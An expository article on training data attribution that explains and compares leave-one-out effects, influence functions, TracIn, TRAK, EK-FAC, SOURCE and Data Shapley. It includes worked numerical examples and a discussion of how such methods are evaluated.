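# Metagradients and small learned models for estimating the value of training data

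## What does it mean to put a value on a training example?

Training data attribution is the part of machine learning that traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. The people who use it want a number for each example. A company might want to know which documents led its language model to repeat a false claim, or which photographs in a large collection are mislabelled and lower a model's accuracy. If thousands of people supply data for one model, others might want to know, for financial reasons, how much of its performance each person accounts for.

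There are several ways to estimate the value of a training example. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a slight change in an example's weight would shift the result. Data Shapley, which borrows from game theory, averages an example's contribution over many possible training sets. Of two newer approaches, one takes a gradient through the entire training run (a metagradient), and the other trains a small model to predict what an example is worth. Before comparing the four, we need to say what they are estimating, because people use the word "value" for quite different quantities.

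### From a training set to one number

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides machine learning into three steps, each with its own symbol: choosing the data, running a learning algorithm on it, and measuring something about the resulting model.

Take a pool of n training examples. Example i has a data weight w_i, which multiplies that example's loss in training (the loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce). A weight of 1 keeps the example and a weight of 0 removes it. The list of all n weights, w, therefore describes a training set. The learning algorithm A turns w into a trained model, and it includes everything about training other than the weights, such as the architecture and the learning rate. The query φ is the behaviour to be explained, expressed as one number. It might be the model's loss on a single test photograph. Chaining the steps gives the model output function:

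f(w) = φ(A(w))

The function f takes a training set and returns the value of the query after training on it. In linear regression, the example Ilyas and Engstrom use, A picks the line with the smallest weighted squared error, and φ is that line's squared error at a test point. In this case f has an exact formula, so it can be computed directly for any data weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so finding f at new data weights requires training again.

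The most direct notion of value is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the query when one example goes and the model trains afresh. Write **1** for the list with every weight at 1, and e_i for the list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The effect is then f(**1** − e_i) − f(**1**). If the query is a test loss and the effect is +0.02, the model does slightly worse without the example, so the example was helping. (Signs differ between papers. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract in the other order.)

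Measuring this for every example requires retraining the model once per example. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images with 50,000 training examples, that means 50,000 extra training runs. Even those would not be enough, because a network usually starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, and doing so for all n training examples takes on the order of n/σ².

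In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter language model on 200 million tokens of text had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. If removing one document shifted that loss by 0.0001, averaging the noise down to the size of the effect would take roughly 13,000 runs with the document and as many without it.

### Value relative to what?

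Experiments show that the value of a training example depends on the query, the training procedure, the random seed and the rest of the training set.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, sorted arithmetic problems by length, from two operators to five, and split each length in half to make eight groups. They then trained models on all 256 combinations of the groups and checked accuracy every two passes through the data. Late in training, the problems that contributed most to each test were those of the same length as the test problems, so the same data can be worth a lot for one test and little for another. The ranking of the groups also depended on how long the models had trained. For five-operator tests, the three- and four-operator problems contributed early on and then levelled off or declined, while the five-operator problems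 became the largest contributors.

The random seed can matter more than the choice of training data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained a small image network on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images each), with 40 seeds for each half. For the median test image, the variance from the seed was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of half. The ratio was only 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset (QNLI) and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). Both language models start from an already trained network, so the seed probably has less effect. Scores computed from a formula instead of by retraining also vary with the seed. *f-INE* (2025) compared scores over three training runs and found that its own varied 64% less, relative to their size, than those of LESS, an existing method.

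Heidari and colleagues use four groups of data to illustrate how the value of training data depends on the rest of the training set. A model passes a test only if its training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. We can think of groups 1 and 2 as copies of one fact, groups 3 and 4 as copies of another, and the test as needing both facts. Adding group 1 to a training set that holds only group 3 makes the model pass, but adding it has no effect if group 2 is already there too. When the training set holds all four groups, the leave-one-out effect of each is zero because its copy remains, even though removing all four would make the model fail.

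### Attribution, valuation and selection

People want these numbers for three purposes. Attribution here means predicting f(w) for a training set that nobody has trained on, and retraining can test the prediction. Valuation means dividing credit or payment. No experiment can settle whether a division is fair, so its defenders appeal to principles, such as that two interchangeable examples should receive the same amount. Selection means choosing what to train on, and it is judged only by how well the resulting model performs.

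Data Shapley gives each of the four groups a value of 1/4, which seems a reasonable way to divide a payment. But these values don help a buyer who can afford only two groups. All four groups are tied, so choosing by value is no better than choosing at random, and only four of the six possible pairs pass the test. The values also fail as predictions, because they add up to 1/2 for every pair, while the true result is 1 for the four pairs that pass and 0 for the other two.

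Real datasets produce the same failure. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain that similar examples get similar Shapley values, so taking the examples with the highest values can fill a training set with duplicates or with examples of a single class. The underlying reason, given in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), is that quite different relationships between data and performance can lead to identical Shapley values, so the values alone cannot identify the best subset. Selection by Shapley value tends to work when the pool contains a lot of noisy data, because selection then mostly means removing the worst examples.

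Success at selection doesn't guarantee good attribution either. A method can clean up a dataset just by ranking the mislabelled examples last, even if its scores are far off about how much deleting any example would change the model. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) argues that tests based on finding noisy labels or selecting data take less compute than retraining tests, but measure only part of a method's quality.

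The purpose also affects how best to use computing time. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) developed two algorithms to estimate influence scores for many queries from a limited number of compute-intensive measurements. One is designed to recover the scores as closely as possible, a goal they link to data valuation, and it concentrates on the queries with the largest scores. The other is designed to predict the results of retraining, and it treats all queries equally.

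### One model or the average model?

Because training involves chance, f(w) has no single value until someone fixes the seed. Let E stand for the average over seeds, and let f̂(w) be a method's prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The reducible error is the gap between the prediction and the average result, and a better method can shrink it. The irreducible error is the scatter of individual runs around their average. It is the same for every method because nothing in the data explains it.

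The irreducible variance from random seeds can be large enough to make a good method look poor. According to Vary and colleagues, if results are averaged over R runs per training set, seed variance divides the measured correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance. With their CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a method that predicted the average result perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single runs. Averaging five runs per training set would raise that to 0.77, and averaging twenty would raise it to 0.92.

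Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data weights always produce the same model and the irreducible error is zero. Their version, which they call single-model attribution, predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different data, whereas the usual version predicts how a new model would turn out on average. Single-model predictions are also more general, because they can be averaged over several seeds to predict the average result, but the average does not reveal what any one model would do.

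Mlodozeniec and colleagues are sceptical of fixed seeds for two reasons. Deleting an example can push every later example into a different batch (the small groups of data that training processes at each step), and training is chaotic enough that a small change may lead to an entirely different solution. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the first problem by setting the example's weight to zero and leaving the batches as they are. The second is harder to dismiss. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), slightly changing a single starting parameter made two short training runs disagree on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions. Single-model attribution therefore needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, and many standard procedures do not.

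The single-model question seems right for investigating a model that already exists. Someone choosing data for a future run can't predict that run's randomness, so they should care about the average across runs. Accuracy figures for the two settings are not directly comparable, because noise limits accuracy only when predicting the average.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). The LDS measures how well a method's scores predict the effect of removing many training examples at once. Leave-one-out effects would be an obvious standard, but measuring them takes too much compute.

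In a hypothetical case, a training set has six examples, and a method has scored how much each one adds to the loss on a test image: A −0.40, B −0.25, C −0.10, D 0.00, E +0.05 and F +0.20. The evaluator draws five random subsets of three examples, trains a model on each and records its loss on the test image. The predicted value for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The evaluator then ranks the predictions and the recorded losses separately, from lowest to highest.

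| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | −0.65 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| A, D, E | −0.35 | 2 | 1.30 | 3 |
| A, C, F | −0.30 | 3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| B, E, F | 0.00 | 4 | 1.60 | 4 |
| C, D, F | +0.10 | 5 | 1.85 | 5 |

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks. For m subsets without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Two subsets are off by one place each, so the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relationship. Evaluators repeat the calculation for many queries and report the average.

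Five subsets are far too few. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 trained models, and evaluators often train several models per subset to average out the effect of the random seed, a procedure described in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025). Vary and colleagues instead estimate the seed noise from two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a bias in the rank correlation that comes from using few subsets. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. The same correction changes the 0.9 in the table above to 1.0, which is a good reason not to rely much on either number.

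An LDS also depends on the removal fraction, the share of the training set missing from each subset. Vary and colleagues leave out half the data, while Ilyas and Engstrom test much smaller deletions, including 1%. Small deletions should be easier to predict for methods that extrapolate from the full training set.

Even a high LDS leaves some important properties of the predictions untested, including their scale. Multiplying all six scores in the example by 1,000 would leave the LDS at 0.9, though the predicted losses would be absurd. Ilyas and Engstrom found this problem in two established attribution methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, whose predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. They had to rescale the predictions to draw them on the same plot as the true losses. A rank correlation can't show whether a deletion will raise the loss by 0.01 or by 1.

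The linear datamodeling score (LDS) removes examples at random, but people usually remove data for a reason, such as taking out everything by one author. If an example has one duplicate, a random 1% deletion removes both copies only about once in 10,000 draws, so the LDS rarely shows what happens when both are gone. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses the LDS alongside a brittleness test, which removes the examples that a method ranks as most influential and counts how many must be removed before the model's prediction flips.

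Adding up individual scores also discards any effect that examples have only in combination. Heidari and colleagues measured how much this worsens predictions in an experiment with eight groups of data. One of their predictors, which could represent combinations, had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining. When they reduced the same predictor to one score per group and added up the scores, as the LDS requires, the correlation fell to 0.386.

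## How do influence functions and data Shapley assign values?

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much a fitted model depended on single observations, mostly in small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. Data Shapley is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among its players.

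### The slope at the full training set

Suppose we know f(**1**), the value of the query after training on everything, and want to predict f(w) for slightly different data weights. The simplest prediction treats f as a straight line near **1**:

f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + Σ_i (w_i − 1) · ∂f/∂w_i

The influence function of example i is the slope ∂f/∂w_i, evaluated with every weight at 1. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is −∂f/∂w_i. To predict the effect of removing a group, we add up the predictions for its members, which again ignores combined effects.

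The hard part is finding the slope without retraining. For a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, there is an exact formula. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example i. Training finds the parameters θ(w) that minimize Σ_j w_j ℓ_j(θ). The derivation has four steps:

1. At the bottom of the bowl, the total gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each parameter) is zero: Σ_j w_j ∇ℓ_j(θ(w)) = 0.
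2. This must stay true as w_i changes. The weight matters directly, because it multiplies ∇ℓ_i, and indirectly, because it moves the minimum. Differentiating with respect to w_i gives ∇ℓ_i + H · ∂θ/∂w_i = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction.
3. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives ∂θ/∂w_i = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i.
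4. The query depends on the weights only through the parameters, so the chain rule gives the result:

∂f/∂w_i = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

From right to left, the formula's terms give the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, how far the parameters can move given the rest of the data, and how much the query responds. The middle term, the inverse Hessian, can change whether an example appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed scores for a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images look somewhat alike. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful.

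A model with a single parameter θ shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. Suppose it is trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x_i)². The best θ is the average, 4. Each example adds 1 to the Hessian, so H = 4, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. If the query is θ itself, the influence of that example is 6/4 = 1.5, so the predicted effect of removing it is −1.5. The true effect is −2, because θ falls from 4 to 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.

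The prediction is too small because removing an example also gives the remaining ones more weight, which a linear prediction doesn't account for. In this model, the predicted change always equals the true change multiplied by one minus the fraction of data removed. Deleting 1% of the data makes the prediction 1% too small, and deleting half makes it 50% too small. The linear datamodeling score wouldn't reveal this error, because all its subsets are the same size and so every prediction shrinks by the same factor.

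The formula works well for real convex models with a lot of data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential examples in turn. The predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss matched closely.

### Where neural networks break the formula

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that the loss has second derivatives. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions and often violate the third.

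Developers rarely train networks until the gradient is zero, so the equation in step 1 doesn't hold. The loss is also almost flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The inverse Hessian divides by the curvature, so a nearly flat direction produces a very large score, and a downward-curving one produces a score with the wrong sign. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, damping cuts the multiplier for a direction with curvature 0.001 from 1,000 to about 91.

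Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Adding λ is equivalent to penalizing the parameters for moving away from their current values, so the result describes a retrained model that is kept near the original. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) cite this shift away from the leave-one-out effect as one reason to doubt influence functions for language models.

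Koh and Liang got encouraging results from a small convolutional network that had not converged. It had 2,616 parameters, and with damping of 0.01, the predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. Training from scratch could have produced quite different parameters, so this was an easier test than true leave-one-out retraining.

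Influence functions can also be inaccurate when the loss has a kink, as it does in a linear support vector machine. Koh and Liang found that influence functions considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples from such a model. When they smoothed the kink to compute influence, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining rose to 0.95.

Influence functions are also hard to compute. A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. They solve H·s = ∇φ for s by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. Scoring a training example then requires only its gradient and one dot product. This is still a lot of work for a large network, and it doesn't fix the problems with the assumptions.

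### What the main approximations replace

Researchers have proposed many cheaper versions of the formula. Four from between 2020 and 2024 remain the usual points of comparison for newer methods.

**TracIn** drops the Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. If the step uses example i with learning rate η_t, it changes the parameters by −η_t∇ℓ_i(θ_t). When the query is a loss, the step therefore lowers it by approximately

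η_t ∇φ(θ_t) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

TracIn adds up this quantity over all the steps that used example i. It credits each example in a batch of b with its own dot product divided by b. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a small digit-recognition network and found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss from one step to the next.

Computing this for every step means replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says this shortcut may reduce accuracy. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint, because gradients become small once the loss levels off. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the derivation strictly applies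 only to plain gradient descent with one example per step, which would be far too slow in practice.

Garima and colleagues evaluated TracIn by mislabelling 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranking each image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for another method. All three methods used only the last layer of the network, so the result may not hold for influence functions computed on the whole network.

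TracIn divides the fall in loss during training among the training examples, rather than estimating the effect of deleting each one. If a dataset has two copies of an example, both receive credit, although deleting just one would change very little. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage over leave-one-out effects. It is an advantage for finding out where a model learned something, but not for predicting the effect of deleting one copy.

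**TRAK** replaces the network with a simpler model. Park and colleagues approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, close to where training ended. Training then resembles logistic regression in which each example's features are its gradients, and statisticians have long had a good formula for leaving out one example of a logistic regression. Because these gradients have millions of entries, TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that shortens them to a few thousand while roughly preserving their dot products. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting formula in compact form. With g̃ for a shortened gradient of the network's output and p_i for the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of example i, it is:

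score_i = g̃_queryᵀ (Σ_j g̃_j g̃_jᵀ)⁻¹ g̃_i · (1 − p_i)

The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. The last factor gives low scores to examples on which the model is already confident and correct. TRAK then averages the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of the random seed. Datamodels are linear predictors fitted to the results of retraining on thousands of random subsets. In Park and colleagues' 2023 experiments, TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

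*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes theoretically how much error each step of TRAK adds. The leave-one-out formula adds almost none. Treating the network as linear can add an error as large as the influence itself, and shortening the gradients from d entries to k shrinks an example's estimated influence on its own prediction to about k/d of its original size. As a result, TRAK's ranking can differ a lot from the true one, but examples with a very large influence can still be told apart from those with a very small one. The shrinkage may help explain why Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale TRAK's predictions. However, the main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, and most modern networks have far more.

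**EK-FAC** keeps the inverse Hessian but approximates it to make it manageable. It first replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information, which has no negative curvature. It then ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block. Within a layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. If we assume that these two vectors are statistically independent, the block can be built from two small matrices, one for inputs and one for outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have 10¹² entries. The two small matrices have two million in total.

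The method described so far is K-FAC, from 2015. EK-FAC, from 2018, makes another pass over the data to correct the curvature estimates, and Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to compute influence functions for large language models. The correction may not be worth the extra pass. When Sindlinger and colleagues tested both methods on the same retrieval task, an average of 56.1% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the right kind with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC.

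**SOURCE**, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, accounts for training stopping before it reaches a minimum. It uses approximate unrolling, which follows the effect of a weight change forward through a simplified version of the training run. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay about the same within each.

To see what this achieves, take one direction with curvature h and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. Giving an example slightly more weight moves the parameters a little further at every step, but each later step also undoes a fraction ηh of the movement so far. The total movement is the example's gradient multiplied by

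η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² + … ≈ (1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h

The table compares this multiplier with those of other methods for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so that ηK = 10.

| Method | Multiplier | Steep direction (h = 1) | Nearly flat direction (h = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1/h | 1 | 1,000 |
| Influence function with damping of 0.01 | 1/(h + 0.01) | 0.99 | 91 |
| TracIn | ηK | 10 | 10 |
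| SOURCE | (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h | 1 | 9.95 |

TracIn overstates the effect tenfold in the steep direction because it doesn't account for later steps undoing earlier ones. The influence function overstates it a hundredfold in the nearly flat direction because 1,000 steps are far too few to reach the minimum. SOURCE is accurate in both directions, but only because the example has the constant gradients and curvature that SOURCE assumes. In real training, gradients and curvature change continuously, and SOURCE also needs a separate curvature estimate for each segment. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE out of their comparison because it doesn't scale well to large numbers of queries.

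### What kinds of examples get high scores?

Two evaluations from 2026 used controlled data to test whether the examples with the highest scores are related to the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed a property from the training text and checked that the model lost the matching ability. They trained GPT-2-style language models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, they picked four patterns, such as words like "anymore" that normally need a negation nearby. For each pattern, they trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences containing that pattern. Removing sentences containing "anymore" and similar words reduced the largest model's accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For factual knowledge, they removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact,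 such as Warsaw and Poland.

They then kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed text was probably responsible for the full model's success on them. To focus on the property itself, they ranked about 5 million training sentences for each test sentence by the difference between their influence on it and their influence on a nearly identical incorrect sentence. They counted how many of the top ten had the property.

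The comparison included K-FAC, a plain gradient similarity that amounts to TracIn with only the final checkpoint, and TrackStar, a 2025 method that estimates curvature from shortened gradients. The results varied widely between properties:

- For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right pattern.
- For words like "anymore" and for the word order of certain questions, the best results reached 51%.
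- For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", no method did better than 30%.
- For facts, the best result was 35% with one collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was weakest throughout. This fits the view that the curvature term is worth the extra computation. But BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found reflexives with 100% precision and matched the best attribution method on question word order, though the best attribution method beat it on the other properties.

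A low percentage here is not necessarily a failure, because a sentence without a reflexive, such as "The boy hurt his knee", could plausibly help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Among the top ten sentences that K-FAC retrieved for Wikipedia facts, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Some of these may have taught the model to favour a particular answer, but others look like side effects of the method. The evaluation divided each gradient by its length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence, and about a fifth of the retrieved items were fragments without a finite verb, such as a city and a date.

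Sindlinger and colleagues did not delete the top-ranked sentences and retrain, so they could not separate helpful indirect evidence from noise. The factual results also rest on few cases, because filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts in one collection and 261 in the other. All the models were small by current standards, and each configuration used one random seed.

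In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined a different explanation for high scores: two examples may have similar gradients because their answers look alike. This is normally hard to test because questions about the same subject tend to come in the same format, so they rewrote five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and computer code, in seven answer formats each. The formats were of three kinds: true/false or yes/no answers, a choice among four options, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each of the 35 combinations of benchmark and format, and compared the gradients by cosine similarity.

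Gradients vary a lot within a single dataset, which lowers the measured similarity between any two datasets. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average similarity of two datasets by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average similarities within each. After the correction, the similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same class of format, and about zero between versions of the same benchmark in two different classes of format. This pattern held for several model families, for models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining until after instruction tuning.

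They also looked at the data that LESS, a selection method that extends TracIn, chose for three tests. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the data chosen for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the available pool. Worked-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the data chosen for a reasoning test as in the pool (1.7 times if the pool is classified differently), and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the data chosen for a test that calls for them.

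Training on multiple-choice questions may well lower the loss on other multiple-choice questions, whatever their subject, and in that case the gradients measure influence correctly. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the matching format often improves test scores. It is still a mistake to read a high similarity score as evidence that two examples involve the same skill. Their experiment covers only plain gradient similarity, without a Hessian. An inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and a direction that many examples share because of their format is probably one of these. Curvature corrections might therefore reduce the problem, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with K-FAC or EK-FAC.

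### Data Shapley

Influence functions start from the full training set and make a small change. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, considers every training set that could be built from the same examples. Let v(S) be the performance of a model trained on the subset S, such as its accuracy on a target set (the held-out data used to measure performance). For a set N of n examples, the Shapley value of example i is:

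s_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the marginal contribution, the gain from adding example i to the subset S. The factorials give every subset size the same total weight and split that weight equally among the subsets of that size. We would get the same number by adding the examples one at a time in every possible order and averaging the gain from adding example i.

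With two examples there are only two orders, so the value of example 1 is:

s_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Suppose accuracy is 50% with no data, 70% with example 1 alone, 60% with example 2 alone and 74% with both. Example 1 adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17. Example 2 adds 10 or 4, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full gain of 24 points. The leave-one-out contributions are 14 and 4, which add up to only 18. Either example can provide the missing 6 points, so removing just one doesn't lose them.

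Supporters of Shapley values defend them with four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the total gain, v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two examples that make the same contribution to every subset receive the same value.
- **Null player:** an example that never changes performance receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** if performance is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two target sets, each example's value is the sum of its values for the two.

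Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies all four properties. Efficiency is necessary for paying out a fixed sum, because the shares have to add up to the total. Predicting the effect of a deletion doesn't require efficiency, and dropping it allows other weightings, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight whatever its size.

Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for all but tiny datasets. Fifty examples have about 10¹⁵ subsets, and each subset requires its own trained model. Researchers instead sample random orders in which to add the examples. For CIFAR-10, a single order means training up to 50,000 models, one after each added image, and gives only one noisy measurement per image. If those measurements varied by one percentage point, averaging them to within a hundredth of a point would take about 10,000 orders, or 500 million training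 runs. Ghorbani and Zou save time by stopping each order once performance is close to that of the full set, because later examples add almost nothing. Estimating the values for a large network is still impractical, which is one reason researchers have trained networks to predict them.

A Shapley value describes a learning procedure, not a particular model. It averages over models trained on anywhere from 10 examples to nearly all the data, and most of them are very different from the model that a company released. If v is an average over seeds, two models trained on the same data with different seeds would have identical Shapley values, even if only one of them had learned a false claim.

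### Shapley values within one training run

In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the Shapley formula to each step of a single training run. The players are the examples in the current batch, and the payoff is how much the step lowers the loss on the target set.

At step t the parameters are θ_t. If only a subset S of the batch took part, the next parameters would be θ_t − (η_t/b) Σ_{i∈S} ∇ℓ_i(θ_t), where b is the size of the full batch. Let φ be the loss on the target set. For a small step, the reduction in φ is approximately:

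u_t(S) ≈ (η_t/b) Σ_{i∈S} ∇φ(θ_t) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

This is a sum with one term per example, so example i contributes the same amount to any subset it joins. Its first-order Shapley value at this step is the average of those contributions, which is (η_t/b) ∇φ(θ_t) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t). Computing it doesn't require sampling subsets or retraining models. Because Shapley values are linear, the example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values at the steps that included it.

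The result is the same as TracIn's formula for batches, computed at every step. Garima and colleagues had considered the full sum impractical because it requires either replaying the training run or choosing the queries before training. In-Run Data Shapley uses the second approach, so it suits someone who knows in advance which target set matters, but it doesn't help explain a strange output discovered after the model's release.

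The method adds little compute to training because it never stores a separate gradient for each example. For a single layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of an input vector a and an output gradient s, a structure that K-FAC also uses. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore (a · a′)(s · s′). Training already computes these vectors, so the method only has to add the target examples to the batch and take the dot products. Adding one target example to a batch of 64 means processing about 1.6% more data, plus computing the dot products. A second-order version also accounts for interactions within the batch, so that two similar examples in the same step share credit for what they have in common. This version takes longer because it needs products with the Hessian.

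Neither version tracks how an early step alters the later ones, because each step's game starts from the parameters that training actually reached and assumes they would have been the same without example i. If an example moves the parameters early on and the next thousand steps undo most of that movement, the example keeps all its credit. In the table above, for instance, the steep direction has a total of 10, although the effect that survives is 1. An example can also get too little credit if it moves the model early on into a region where the model learns faster from everything that follows. In-Run Data Shapley gives a reasonable account of when the loss fell and which examples were present, but predicting what would have happened without an example requires carrying its effect through all the remaining steps.

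### How the two families are related

A construction from game theory connects influence functions with data Shapley. In 1972 Guillermo Owen extended games from whole subsets to probabilities. Suppose each example i joins the training set with probability x_i, independently of the others, and let F(x) be the expected performance. This multilinear extension agrees with v whenever all the probabilities are 0 or 1. Owen showed that the Shapley value is an integral of its slope:

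s_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (t, t, …, t) dt

The integral runs along the diagonal from the empty set, where t = 0, to the full set, where t = 1. At t, the slope is the average gain from adding example i to a random subset that contains each of the other examples with probability t. A particular subset of size k has probability t^k (1 − t)^(n−1−k), and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, which is the weight in Shapley's formula.

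For the two examples above, the slope for example 1 is 20(1 − t) + 14t, or 20 − 6t. Its integral from t = 0 to t = 1 is 17, the Shapley value. At t = 1 the slope is 14, the contribution that example 1 makes when the other one is already present. In general, the slope at the end of the diagonal is the exact leave-one-out contribution, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which influence functions are designed to estimate. Data Shapley instead averages the slope over the whole diagonal, giving every point equal weight.

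The match is not perfect, because fractional values have different meanings in the two functions. In Owen's extension, ½ means that an example is present half the time, while in f(w) it means that the example is always present but its loss counts half as much. The two functions agree when every weight is 0 or 1, but their slopes can differ, which is why the influence function predicted −1.5 in the example with four numbers when the true effect was −2.

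At the minimum of a convex loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so the influence scores −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_i also add up to zero, however good the model is. The scores measure only how examples matter relative to one another, because doubling every example's weight doesn't move the minimum. A payment scheme built directly on these scores would charge some contributors as much in total as it paid the others. Shapley values, by contrast, add up to the whole gain from training.

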